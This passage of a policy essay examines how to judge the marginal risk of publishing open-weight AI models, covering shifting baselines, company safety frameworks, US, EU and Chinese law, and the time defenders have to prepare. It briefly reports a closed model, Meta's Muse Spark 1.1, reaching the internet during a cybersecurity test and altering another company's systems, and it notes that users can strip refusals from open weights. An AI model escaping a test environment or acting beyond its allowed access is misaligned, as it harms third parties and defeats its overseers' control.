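Developers and policymakers have since widely adopted the idea. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models before publishing it, a 2025 US export rule used a threshold that moved with the best open-weight model, and Tse and colleagues weigh marginal risk throughout their framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thinks safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers have no shared baseline, so two developers can report a "low marginal risk" and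 mean different things.

### One release, three baselines

Suppose a company wants to publish a model called X, and 1,000 criminals a year try to write an exploit for some difficult target. All the numbers here are invented. 2% of the criminals succeed with only a search engine, 11% succeed with the best open-weight model already public, and 12% would succeed with X.

The criminals can also try a hosted model, which would enable 20% of them to succeed if it complied with their requests. Its safeguards block nine in ten of them, who use the search engine instead. Of the 100 who get through, 20 succeed, and of the 900 who are blocked, 18 succeed, for a total of 38.

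| What the criminals have without X | Successes per 1,000 | Successes X adds |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 20 | 100 |
| A hosted model with safeguards | 38 | 82 |
| The best existing open-weight model | 110 | 10 |

A critic can correctly calculate that X adds 100 successful attacks a year while the company correctly calculates that it adds 10.

The figure for the hosted model is the least stable. If its safeguards turned away only half the criminals, 110 would succeed and X would add 10 attacks instead of 82. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend checking how well a hosted model's safeguards work rather than assuming it is safer.

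Each baseline suits a different decision. A government can use the search engine baseline to judge how far AI as a whole has changed the threat, and so how much defence it needs. The hosted model is the right comparison for a company choosing between publishing X and selling access to it. The existing open-weight model is the right comparison for estimating what withholding X would achieve today, provided it is a substitute for X. If the existing model needs a rack of servers and X runs on a laptop, X adds much more than 10 attacks among people who have only a laptop.

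Even "existing models" is ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models or only its competitors' models. If a company's own models count, it can release one model and then use it to justify releasing the next. The same paper recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

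A practical reason to use the oldest baseline, a world without language models, is that decades of crime records cover it, while hardly any records cover a world that has last month's best open-weight model but not this month's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from this baseline. It first estimates each risk without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice, and then estimates what the models add.

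### Small steps and a large total

The main objection to using existing open-weight models as the baseline is that the baseline moves. Each release becomes part of what is "already public", and the next is judged only by how much it adds. If a rule tolerates an increase of ε per release, n releases can add nε without breaking it.

From DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) rose by 18.5 points, more than three-quarters of the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. The rise came in seven steps. Six were under four points, and four of those were under two.

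Suppose a regulator had blocked any release that raised the record by five points or more. The rule would have blocked DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, because R1 was 6.7 points above the record. DeepSeek's update of V3 would have passed on 24 March, because it raised the record by only 4.1 points. R1 was 2.7 points better than that update, so DeepSeek could have released it the same day. Every later record would also have passed. If the other models had still appeared on schedule, the rule would have delayed R1 by nine weeks and would not have changed the floor in April 2026. DeepSeek could have avoided the delay by publishing a weaker version of R1 first.

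ECI points measure general capability, not danger, so the risk need not have grown in proportion. But the arithmetic is the same for any measure of risk with a moving baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe enough compared with the last one while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small marginal risks can compound over successive releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and rejects using all available models as the baseline, since models without adequate safeguards are already widespread.

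Defenders of the moving baseline could point out that other industries compare new products with existing ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the current state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the comparison keeps total risk the same or lowers it. A new open-weight model doesn't replace the old ones, which remain available. Williams and colleagues add that an airline would hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

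One remedy is a fixed threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, puts a model in the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Competitors' later releases therefore don't affect the comparison. A rule like this would always compare X with the search engine.

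The drawback of a fixed threshold is that it can keep forbidding releases after the capability it guards against is public. If the limit were 80 more attacks a year than with a search engine alone, the existing open-weight model, which adds 90, would already exceed it. Blocking X would then prevent 10 of 120 attacks and deprive every honest user of X.

Whoever sets a fixed threshold can also change it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, records that one developer changed its policy for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and disclosed the change in its log. In another case, a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI development changed from "can or has been used" to "has been used", so the definition no longer covered a model that could do this but hadn't yet.

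Another remedy is to keep a running total, with each developer reporting both the rise over the current record and the rise since a fixed date. For Kimi K2.6, these would have been 1.7 points over the record and 18.5 points since December 2024. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable. Developers can reduce it by tightening safeguards on hosted models, but they can't do this with published weights, so preparation for those has to consist of better defences or of stopping releases before the total gets that high.

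A running total needs somebody to keep it and to refuse a release when the allowance runs out. The refused developer could fairly complain that its competitors had used up most of the allowance, but its release would be the only one anybody could still prevent.

### Developers who point to each other

Suppose two companies have equally good finished models, either of which would raise the floor by six points. Each company thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will publish this month, so it expects its own release to add a tenth of six points, or 0.6, and decides that this is acceptable. Both publish, and the floor rises by six points.

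Each company's forecast about the other was correct, partly because the other was reasoning in the same way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the result as each company behaving recklessly in part because it expects its competitors to. Hindsight doesn't settle who was responsible, because the floor would be the same if only one of the two models had been released.

Courts have faced a similar puzzle. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine. Some jurisdictions hold all five operators liable anyway.

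Comparing a release only with weights that are already public, and not with those a competitor is expected to publish, removes much of the circularity. The first company to release must then justify the full six points. A company that follows can say that its release adds little, but that claim now rests on a file anyone can download rather than on a prediction that helps make itself true. The rule still rewards waiting for someone else to go first, and it doesn't address a long series of small increases in capability.

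### Whether it helps to refuse to match a public model

People who defend open weights ask what blocking a release would achieve. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of Drupal, a widely used program for building websites, argues that a government should block a release only with clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just send people to another country or website. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one would eventually.

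His second condition is hard to meet when equally good weights are already public. A developer that withholds its model gives up the benefits of releasing it, and attackers download the public one instead.

Refusing to release a model can still be worthwhile even when an equally good one is already public. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without adding to misuse. They wrote mainly about hosted models, but the conditions also apply to publishing weights.

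- Bad actors know about the other model. They may not, if it is obscure and the new one comes from a famous company.
- They can switch to it easily. This is usually true between two open-weight models that run on the same hardware, and less often true between a hosted model and an open-weight one.
- The two models are no more useful together than apart. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because one model may be strong where the other is weak.

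The harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people who use a model, whether or not another model gives equally bad advice. Withholding a model that is no more capable than a public one therefore does little to stop a well-informed attacker, who can use the public one, but it may do more to prevent accidents and hinder careless criminals.

The defenders' argument is also narrower than it seems, because it is strongest for a model that only matches the floor, and the floor rises when models exceed it. Someone can accept that gpt-oss-120b added nothing to general capability and still object to the seven releases that raised the record from 133 to 152.

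### What company frameworks let a competitor change

Companies that sell hosted models face a similar choice, since they can ask whether their safeguards are still worth keeping once a competitor offers the same capability without them. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these explicitly or implicitly assessed risk relative to competitors' models.

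| Company and version | What a competitor's model could change | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | the safeguards OpenAI requires for the same capability | the competitor's model has High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced in February 2026) | the safeguards Anthropic requires | the competitor has passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon will, without equivalent measures |
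| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | how strongly Google DeepMind protects a model's weights | public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | whether Meta's model counts as a critical risk | the harm could happen without Meta's model |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It said it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, announce any adjustment, satisfy itself that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The clause still drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

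In mid-2026 OpenAI was using both kinds of baseline. Its governance framework used the tools of 2021 as the baseline for deciding whether a model gave dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons, while its Preparedness Framework let a competitor's current model affect how much protection a dangerous model needed. This combination is defensible because the company would at least have to admit that its model was dangerous before relaxing any protections.

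Anthropic's clause became broader over time. The 2023 version of its policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. From October 2024, the policy allowed them if a competitor was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This let Anthropic act on a forecast, which invited the circular reasoning described above. In return, the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

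Meta included the comparison in its definition of danger. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, that means that once two equally dangerous models exist, neither is critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

To use clauses like OpenAI's and Anthropic's properly, a company has to establish what the competitor's model can do, how good that model's safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would add to the total risk. The first two are difficult to establish for a model the competitor hosts. Anthropic could not say for certain whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold when it released the model in May 2025. Both are much easier to establish for an open-weight model, because anyone can test it and anyone with the hardware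 can remove its refusals.

A powerful open-weight release is therefore the kind of event most likely to satisfy these clauses. It could raise the floor and give companies that host their own models a reason to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor would then offer little reassurance, since almost any safeguard on a hosted model is better than one users can remove. Its promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk would matter more, because safeguards on the hosted service would still stop some people who misuse it. Many of them could not run a model the size of Kimi K3 themselves and might not look for a host that would.

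## How the law treats published weights

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, so governments have begun to make binding rules. US rules have mostly excluded published weights. The European Union regulates the companies that publish them, and in October 2026 China proposed licensing the export of the most capable ones. All these rules depend on governments being able to give a company orders, so they are much more useful before publication than after.

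### The American rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first tried to regulate weights in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Developers needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for companies from favoured countries. The rule also covered weights trained outside the United States if the data centre used chips subject to American export law.

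The classification excluded published weights. It also excluded some closed ones, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains: a closed model needed no licence if it was less powerful than the most powerful published model. The threshold at date t was therefore

the larger of 10^26 and the training compute of the largest published model at t.

With this rule, BIS wrote the marginal-risk argument into law, but it measured a model's power in training operations, which are a poor guide to capability. The weights of xAI's Grok 4 would still have needed a licence after Kimi K2.5, a slightly better model trained with far less compute, was free to download. The threshold also would not have moved until somebody published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Llama 3.1-405B took less than half of that.

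BIS exempted published weights from its controls because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, according to a passage quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Its security guidelines for approved data centres (BIS, 2025) required special protection for any connection fast enough to leak a controlled model's weights within six months. For a one-terabyte file, that is any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second. The same guidelines exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The rules therefore allowed a company to publish a file for everyone even though they barred it from letting a foreign rival copy that file.

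Nobody had to obtain a licence under 4E091. Compliance was due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS had not believed that any existing model met the criteria anyway.

### Why publication takes a file out of export control

The exemption for published weights followed an older principle. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, cover software and technology as well as goods, but section 734.7 excludes software that is already widely available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this exclusion with an exception for "informational materials" in sanctions law and traces both to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

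Section 734.7 is a regulation, so the Commerce Department can amend it to narrow this protection. The department has done so for computer files that are ready to use for making a gun, which remain subject to export control even after somebody posts them online. It could try the same with model weights. The exception in sanctions law is harder to remove because Congress wrote it into a statute.

The First Amendment might also protect weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment safeguards anyway. A government that wanted to license publication would therefore probably have to defend the system in court, and winning would matter little if the developer had already posted the file.

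### The legal basis of the June 2026 directive

The letter that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied export law to hosted models. It was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately, without publishing a rule, that it now needs a licence. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department claimed the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also claimed the power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The letter nevertheless covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

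The weakest part of the case is the claim that using a hosted model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology is an export only if it amounts to a "release". Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable user sees only answers, never the weights or code, and that BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The 2025 data-centre guidelines had also allowed approved companies to offer hosted access to AI models.

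The government could reply that foreign developers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the regulations don't treat showing the compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling on the question less likely.

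The Harvard Law Review essay says that giving a foreigner the weights themselves is probably a release. So the government's legal position is strongest when a company privately sends a controlled file abroad, weaker when it sells access to a hosted model, and weakest once the file is public. Nobody has yet tested what would happen if BIS sent an "is informed" letter to an American developer the day before it planned to publish. The developer could argue that posting the weights would make them published software, and BIS could answer that the posting itself needed a licence.

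### The federal review of models before release

A review before release would be early enough to matter. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials then test the models' cyber abilities on classified benchmarks. The order forbids treating this procedure as a compulsory licence, according to *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), a Russian news report.

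On 4 August, White House officials told the leading American companies that the review would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exclusion applied to open models generally, "at least for now". These accounts rely on unnamed sources because the framework was secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September and that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results or who took part. Forkast reports that, under the framework's terms, no part of it may be read as restricting open models after their release.

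The exclusion may be temporary. On 12 August, Wired reported that the White House planned to add open models to the review once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with changes expected within months. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had probably reached that level in general capability, but the review concerns cyberattack, where open models have been further behind. Including such a model would achieve little by itself, because Moonshot would have to volunteer its unreleased model to the American government and has little reason to do so.

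Officials and companies gave several reasons for not regulating open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted to support American open-source AI and said a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open models improve AI security. Pierre Stock of Mistral told CNN that companies can use open models to build cyber defences suited to their own needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

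In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open models but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be odd if that decision excused version 1.2 from a test that version 1.1 would have had to take.

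Reviewers can test an open model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weaker because it understates the difference, since a host can refuse to fine-tune a model for a suspicious customer.

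### What the European Union can order

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, developers don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model if they publish its weights under a free and open licence, along with information on its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

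The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. Developers of such models have the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. Article 55 requires them to

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

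These duties are most useful before publication. Protecting the weights against theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer learns of an incident involving a private copy only if somebody reports it. The Act partly accounts for this by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. Recital 112, which explains this duty, describes early notice as especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

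The strongest power is in Article 93, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce such a request with a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't define the recall of a model, but it defines the recall of an AI system, the finished product built on a model, as a measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return to the provider or its removal from service.

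The provider of a hosted model could comply by blocking European users. An open-weight provider could delete its own download pages, close its service, ask Hugging Face to remove other copies and warn the users it knew about. Even if fined, it could not disable copies on other people's computers or stop users from uploading the model again, as they did with WizardLM-2.

Article 93 also applies only to providers. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result does not usually become a provider with full responsibility for the altered model, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. National authorities can separately order a company to withdraw an AI system that presents a risk, so they could act against businesses selling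 products built on the model. Özcan and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for the risks of open weights. The Act's recall power, for example, is broadly written, but once copies have been downloaded it can only stop the developer from distributing more.

### China's draft export licence

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list and opened a month of public comment. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the part on frontier models. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or training methods of a model that met any one of three tests:

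- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it is at a "global leading" level, which means in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

No released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test, and only four, including Kimi K3, met the second. The third test is much broader because a model can qualify on overall performance, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it receives, and the draft names no official ranking. Developers could avoid the size test by building slightly smaller models, but a model that set a new open-weight record would be hard to keep out of every top ten.

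Like American law, the draft exempts technology that is already public, so the Chinese models that people have already downloaded would stay free to circulate. It is less clear whether posting new weights online would count as exporting them. An interim system, in force since 16 October, requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. It applies when a company sells or licenses the technology abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the commerce ministry specifies. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. If posting doesn't count, the draft would resemble the American rule of 2025, which controlled private transfers but not publication.

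ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models mainly as protection of intellectual property rather than an attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from the public. Whatever the motive, refusing a licence would keep a model's weights out of circulation. In the short term, however, the proposal may encourage publication. It exempts anything already public, so companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model to date, on 4 November, during the comment period. It may have planned that date all along, but the interim system did not stop the release.

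### Hosts, businesses and private copies

Khawam's condition for export controls on open weights is that they apply "only at the right chokepoints". This is also a useful test for the other measures. The table shows which people and activities each measure affects.

| Measure | Act of publishing | Large hosts | Business users | Private copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US classification 4E091 (rescinded in 2025) | exempt | no | no | no |
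| US review before release (as of August 2026) | excluded | no | no | no |
| EU AI Act | duties on the developer | the developer's own service | companies selling products built on the model | no |
| China's draft licence | possibly, for the most capable models | no | no | no |
| US liability for hosting Chinese models (under discussion) | no | yes | those that rely on hosts | no |
| US sanctions on a Chinese developer (under discussion) | no | possibly | yes | no |

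MacCarthy would back the federal review with a ban on models that fail it, since the review would otherwise have little force. He argues that a US ban could work because people would need Hugging Face to get the weights or an American cloud company to run them, but people can also share weights by BitTorrent and run them on their own hardware. He is more convincing when he makes the more modest claim that a ban would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use them. He accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore hosts, and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them.

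Businesses are the easiest users to influence because they have lawyers and something to lose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions on Moonshot could stop American companies from paying for its services. It is less certain that they could stop a company from downloading its published weights for free, since the developer might argue that the weights are informational materials.

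National Law Review warns that the way a company uses a Chinese model can create a risk of violating export controls. For example, an engineer who pastes controlled technical data into a service hosted in China may be exporting that data. Running a downloaded copy on the company's own servers avoids this particular problem, so existing law can give a cautious business a reason to prefer open weights.

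None of these measures makes it an offence for a private person to keep a copy, and the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. A government could ban possession, as many do with child sexual abuse images, one of MacCarthy's comparisons. A ban would deter many people who have no strong reason to keep the file. But a model on a private drive leaves few outward signs, so the police would mostly find it while investigating its owner for something else.

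## The time between the frontier and public availability

The law can do little about copies people already hold, so much of the protection against a published model has to come from preparing for it. The preparation interval is the time available to do this. For a capability x, let H(x) be the date on which any model first has it, and T(x), as before, the date on which somebody first publishes weights that have it. The interval is then

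P(x) = T(x) − H(x).

If a hosted model can first write a certain kind of exploit in April and an open-weight model can first do so in September, defenders have five months to prepare. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time for defenders with access to the best hosted systems. The lags measured in 2026, such as Epoch AI's average of four months, start at the hosted model's public release and cover only gaps that have already closed.

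### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain where the interval comes from. A developer turns money into computing power and computing power into performance. Better chips make the first step cheaper every year, and better algorithms do the same for the second. If a developer spends i on training compute, the model's performance is

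p = f(i),

and the same i gives a higher p each year. This has two consequences. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead. They usually reach a new capability first. Smaller companies follow, then individuals, and by that time the leaders have gone further.

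Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would match the leader's model in about three and a half years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3.8), and one with half the budget would match it in about six months.

This calculation assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. If the developer with half the budget publishes its weights, everyone else gets the capability after six months too. The preparation interval therefore depends mainly on how far the strongest developer willing to publish lags behind the leader. A leader that publishes its own weights eliminates the interval, so Pilz and colleagues advise developers against hastening the spread of advanced models.

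### Adaptation instead of recall

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer". She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models.

Toner objects that this plan targets a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, while the compute needed to reach that level falls every year. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even real nuclear non-proliferation has required a treaty,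 inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and that it was somewhat enforceable only because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

Toner supports limited delays and better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because both give defenders more time. But she disagrees that restrictions can work indefinitely.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what defenders could do before frontier capabilities become publicly available. It divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and damage follows. Most AI policy addresses the first two stages. Adaptation assumes those will happen and addresses the other three, which are the only ones left to act on once weights are public.

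Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few people see sensitive files (defence). It can plant false documents among the real ones so stolen files are less useful (remedy).

Several defenses do not depend on controlling the attacker's chips. Once a software flaw is patched, no model can exploit it, whoever runs the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Pilz and colleagues argue that screening, together with controls on laboratory equipment, could stop people from making a pathogen even when the necessary knowledge is widely available. Toner suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks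 they should expect, and stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest drills for restarting a power grid.

Tse and colleagues make society's resilience one of four factors in setting risk thresholds for open-weight models. On that view, better defences could make it acceptable to release a model that would have been too dangerous to release a year earlier.

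### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest attempt to use the time before public availability to prepare began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (Constellation Research, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners in the scheme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic argued that the model was good enough at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare, according to Willison's summary that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026).

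According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Other developers also want those three abilities, so they were likely to produce a similar model eventually.

About 50 organisations had access at first. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

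The model found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with the older Opus 4.6. In wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, the model found a way to forge the certificates that identify websites, which would let an attacker put up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

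Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table shows how far it had got by 22 May.

| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to see unchecked. If the rest of the 6,202 are confirmed at the same rate as those already checked, about 3,900 are real and serious, and maintainers had patched roughly 2% of them.

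Anthropic says many reports were recent and it may have missed some patches, but it also calls the low number of patches a genuine problem. Many maintainers are volunteers already overwhelmed by poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses fixing their own code moved faster, using Anthropic's public Opus 4.7 model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

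These are Anthropic's own figures, and it benefits from making its model look powerful. But 75 patches are hardly an advertisement for the project.

### Two weeks to patch, months to prepare

Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. AISI puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, which seems to leave plenty of time to patch.

The two-week average probably understates how long patching takes, because it can presumably count only fixed flaws and leaves out the 455 that maintainers knew about but had not fixed. Checking and reporting flaws also takes time. Even if Anthropic made all 530 reports in the 45 days after the launch, reporting 3,900 flaws at that pace would take about 11 months.

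Users then have to install the patch. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Two weeks plus 45 days is about two months, so the interval is long enough to deal with one flaw but much too short for thousands that the same few people have to handle.

Patches can also help attackers, because they show where the flaw was. GLM-5.3 wrote its Firefox exploits from fixes that had not yet reached users, so writing patches faster helps less if people install them slowly. Some equipment rarely gets patches at all. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that the worst effects of cheap offensive AI will fall on industrial systems and connected devices, such as old security cameras and door controls, whose owners often don't know what they have.

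### When open-weight models caught up

Whether open-weight models have matched Mythos Preview depends on the test.

| Possible sign of catching up | Open-weight model | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to match Mythos at finding bugs (SecureWorld) | GLM-5.2 | 10 weeks |
| Completed AISI's simulated network attack once in ten attempts | Kimi K3 | about 16 weeks |
| Beat Claude Fable 5 at finding known flaws, in Z.ai's tests | GLM-5.3 | 21 weeks |
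| Matched the best hosted models at writing browser exploits | none known | – |

The first claim is weak evidence. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are older and weaker than Mythos Preview. Finding bugs is also easier than exploiting them. Anthropic says many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities but miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

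Kimi K3 came closer. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of AISI's simulated attacks, and Kimi K3 finished one, though not reliably. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 still failed at the hardest exploits and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those were Z.ai's own figures, and safeguards may have lowered Fable 5's score. GLM-5.3 scored below both models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

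By early December 2026, eight months after Mythos Preview launched, no independent test seems to have shown an open-weight model equal to it at writing exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be as good, but there seem to be no public results for it.

*Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Counting from 7 April, that implies a match between early September and early November. GLM-5.3's weights came out on 4 September, so his forecast was about right for finding flaws but probably too early for exploiting them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class, with or without published weights, within 6 to 12 months of 2 June, and that period has only just begun.

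### Where the idea is weak

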